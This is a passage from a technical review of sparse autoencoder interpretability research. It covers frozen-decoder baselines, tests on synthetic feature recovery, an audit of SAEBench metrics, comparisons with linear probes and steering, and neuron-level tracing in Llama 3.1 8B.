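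The table gives results for one layer and one SAE design, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input. About 160 features were active per token.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
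| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests covering three layers in two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per version, the tests could easily have missed some real differences.

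An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts but fails to change the intended one. The trained SAE's editing score of 0.720 is about four times as far above 0.5 as the frozen decoder's 0.554. In the other two layers, the baselines came close to the trained SAEs, but the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, little better than an edit that changes nothing.

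The soft-frozen decoder's directions are also not purely random, because training can change them substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.9 and then 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. With the same kind of random directions fixed completely, the score was 0.562. Editing therefore seems to depend on how training changes the directions. Probing with one feature seems not to depend on this, since its score barely changed over the same range (0.64 to 0.67).

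The interpretability score depends on the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Some high-scoring baseline features still look like discoveries, with descriptions such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

These results undermine the usual inference that a dictionary is good because it scores well. A probing score of 0.69 can't show that an SAE has found the network's own concept directions if random directions score as high. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. They describe their work as a criticism of the metrics and not a verdict on SAEs. The table supports that reading, since a poor test can give similar scores to good and bad dictionaries.

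### Recovering features that are known to exist

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial latent vectors with 100 coordinates, which they made by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity on these vectors, then counted how many of the true directions the SAEs recovered.

When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about 6% of vectors and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, while the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most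 common.

The test is hard because the artificial layer has only 100 units. By Garg and colleagues' formulas for storing many features, leaving out constants, a layer needs about 3,200 units for linear probes to read 20 active features out of 3,200, and about 100 for a nonlinear decoder to do so. But TopK succeeded when the directions were equally common, so the task was possible, and the data alone don't explain why the other designs failed. Their reconstructions were good enough to satisfy the training objective without the right directions.

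Frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained version on Gemma, so Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the TopK result is an artefact of the artificial data. But if the benchmarks don't measure whether an SAE has found the right directions, a near tie on them is no evidence that TopK failed to find them. TopK was again ahead on a different artificial dataset, whose features are correlated, as real ones probably are. The average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. This is some reason to prefer TopK, although Paulo and Belrose's TopK SAEs agreed less from run to run than their ReLU SAEs did.

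### Auditing the benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin checked whether each measure gives the same score when the test is repeated, whether the score rises as an SAE trains, and whether it agrees with the ground truth on artificial data.

Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, taken from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B as the SAEs in the table above. From the spread, one can work out how far two single-run scores must differ before the difference is reliable:

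| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Probing with one feature | 0.035 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 |

By this standard, a gap of 0.03 between a trained and a frozen SAE is too small to trust in a single run of the probing test but large enough in the interpretability test. Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability once but averaged their probing scores over three seeds, which reduces the noise. The thresholds cover only noise in the test, and retraining the SAE adds more. The fully trained SAE's editing score of 0.720 had a standard deviation of 0.049 over three seeds, so the baseline's lead of 0.008 in editing is too small to show that the baseline is better.

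Two of the measures were unfit for use. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example from data in which all the doctors are men. The test deletes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* deletes the features that matter most for detecting one class, such as one profession, and checks whether other classes can still be detected. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training continued, even though training should improve an SAE.

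Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with room for 4,096 features, on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones and computed the rank correlation between this match and each benchmark score. The correlation was 0.70 for probing with one feature when the target was a common feature that the SAE had room to learn. It was −0.03 for targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 when the test deleted ten features and −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even when it deleted ten, an SAE that Chanin had built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

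Probing therefore does fairly well in the audit, especially in a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The frozen baselines' high scores don't contradict this, because a probing score can rise with the quality of the dictionary and still be high for a dictionary of random directions. Anyone who reports a probing score should also report a frozen baseline, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend.

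Chanin couldn't check interpretability or causal editing against ground truth, because both tests need real language and the artificial features have no meaning in words. These two tests are among the three measures on which trained and frozen SAEs seemed to tie.

For the audit, Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds for each. Researchers make this kind of comparison when they improve SAEs. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were larger than the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. A small improvement reported from one training run may therefore be due to the seed.

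### Working directly with h

Researchers with labelled examples of a known concept can detect it without an SAE by fitting a logistic regression to h, which produces a CAV. They can also train the classifier on a few SAE features. An SAE computes its features from h, so they can't contain more information about the concept than h does, but they could make it easier to learn. If one feature already tracks the concept, the classifier has to learn only one weight and a threshold, whereas a classifier on raw Gemma activations has to learn 2,304 weights. The advantage should be greatest with few examples or unreliable labels.

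Chanin summarises three results from 2025 that go against this hope. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression on h when data were scarce, when labels contained errors, and when test inputs differed from training inputs. A team at Google DeepMind got similar results on a safety-related detection task and said it was giving SAE research lower priority.

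The losses could arise because evidence for the concept lies in the residual, which classifiers on SAE features don't receive. The evidence may also be spread over many features or affected by absorption. A logistic regression on h avoids all of these problems because it learns its own direction for the concept.

On AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, SAE directions were less effective for steering than a difference of means, the kind of direction that FastCAV computes. They were also less effective than asking the model for the concept in the prompt.

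Part of this deficit may come from choosing the wrong features, since Wang and colleagues' SAEs steered better with features selected for their effect on the output. In an audit a year after these results, Chanin still accepts them and takes them as a sign that the usual benchmarks overstate how useful SAEs are.

### Finding concepts that nobody asked for

These comparisons all start with a concept that someone has already chosen. Training a classifier or writing a prompt for a concept requires having thought of it first, but an SAE learns its features without being given concepts in advance. Defenders of SAEs therefore argue that SAEs are tools for discovering unknown concepts, and that tests on known concepts evaluate them on the wrong task.

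This logic is sound, and it explains why some of the faults described above matter less for discovery. A feature that has exceptions or mixes two concepts can still point an analyst to something in the model that they would have missed. The analyst can then collect labelled examples and compute a more accurate direction from h. If the lead is false, the analyst loses only the time spent checking it. ACE's discovery of the jerseys in basketball photographs followed this pattern, although ACE used k-means rather than an SAE.

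Korznikov and colleagues recount that early work with SAEs on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, which few people would have thought to test. These examples show that an SAE can find a concept, but not how many it misses. Only the tests on artificial data count the misses directly, and in those tests most SAE designs found little beyond the most common features. This weakens the case for using SAEs for discovery, because people are most likely to overlook rare concepts. Training several SAEs with different seeds would find more concepts but take more compute.

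A list of readable features is weak evidence, since partly random SAEs also produce one. A convincing test would give analysts equal numbers of features from a trained SAE, features from a frozen SAE and ordinary neurons, then count how many of their proposed concepts pass an independent check.

Neurons may be a serious alternative to learned concepts. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer, "Austin", to 257 neurons. Using descriptions that a language model had written in advance, they picked out 23 neurons and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Earlier work had used a learned dictionary to find the same six groups in another model. Weakening the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one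 neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

Unlike with the other groups, changing the neurons in the group for the general idea of a state didn't alter the model's top answer. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions, so the example doesn't show how much of the computation depended on the other 234.
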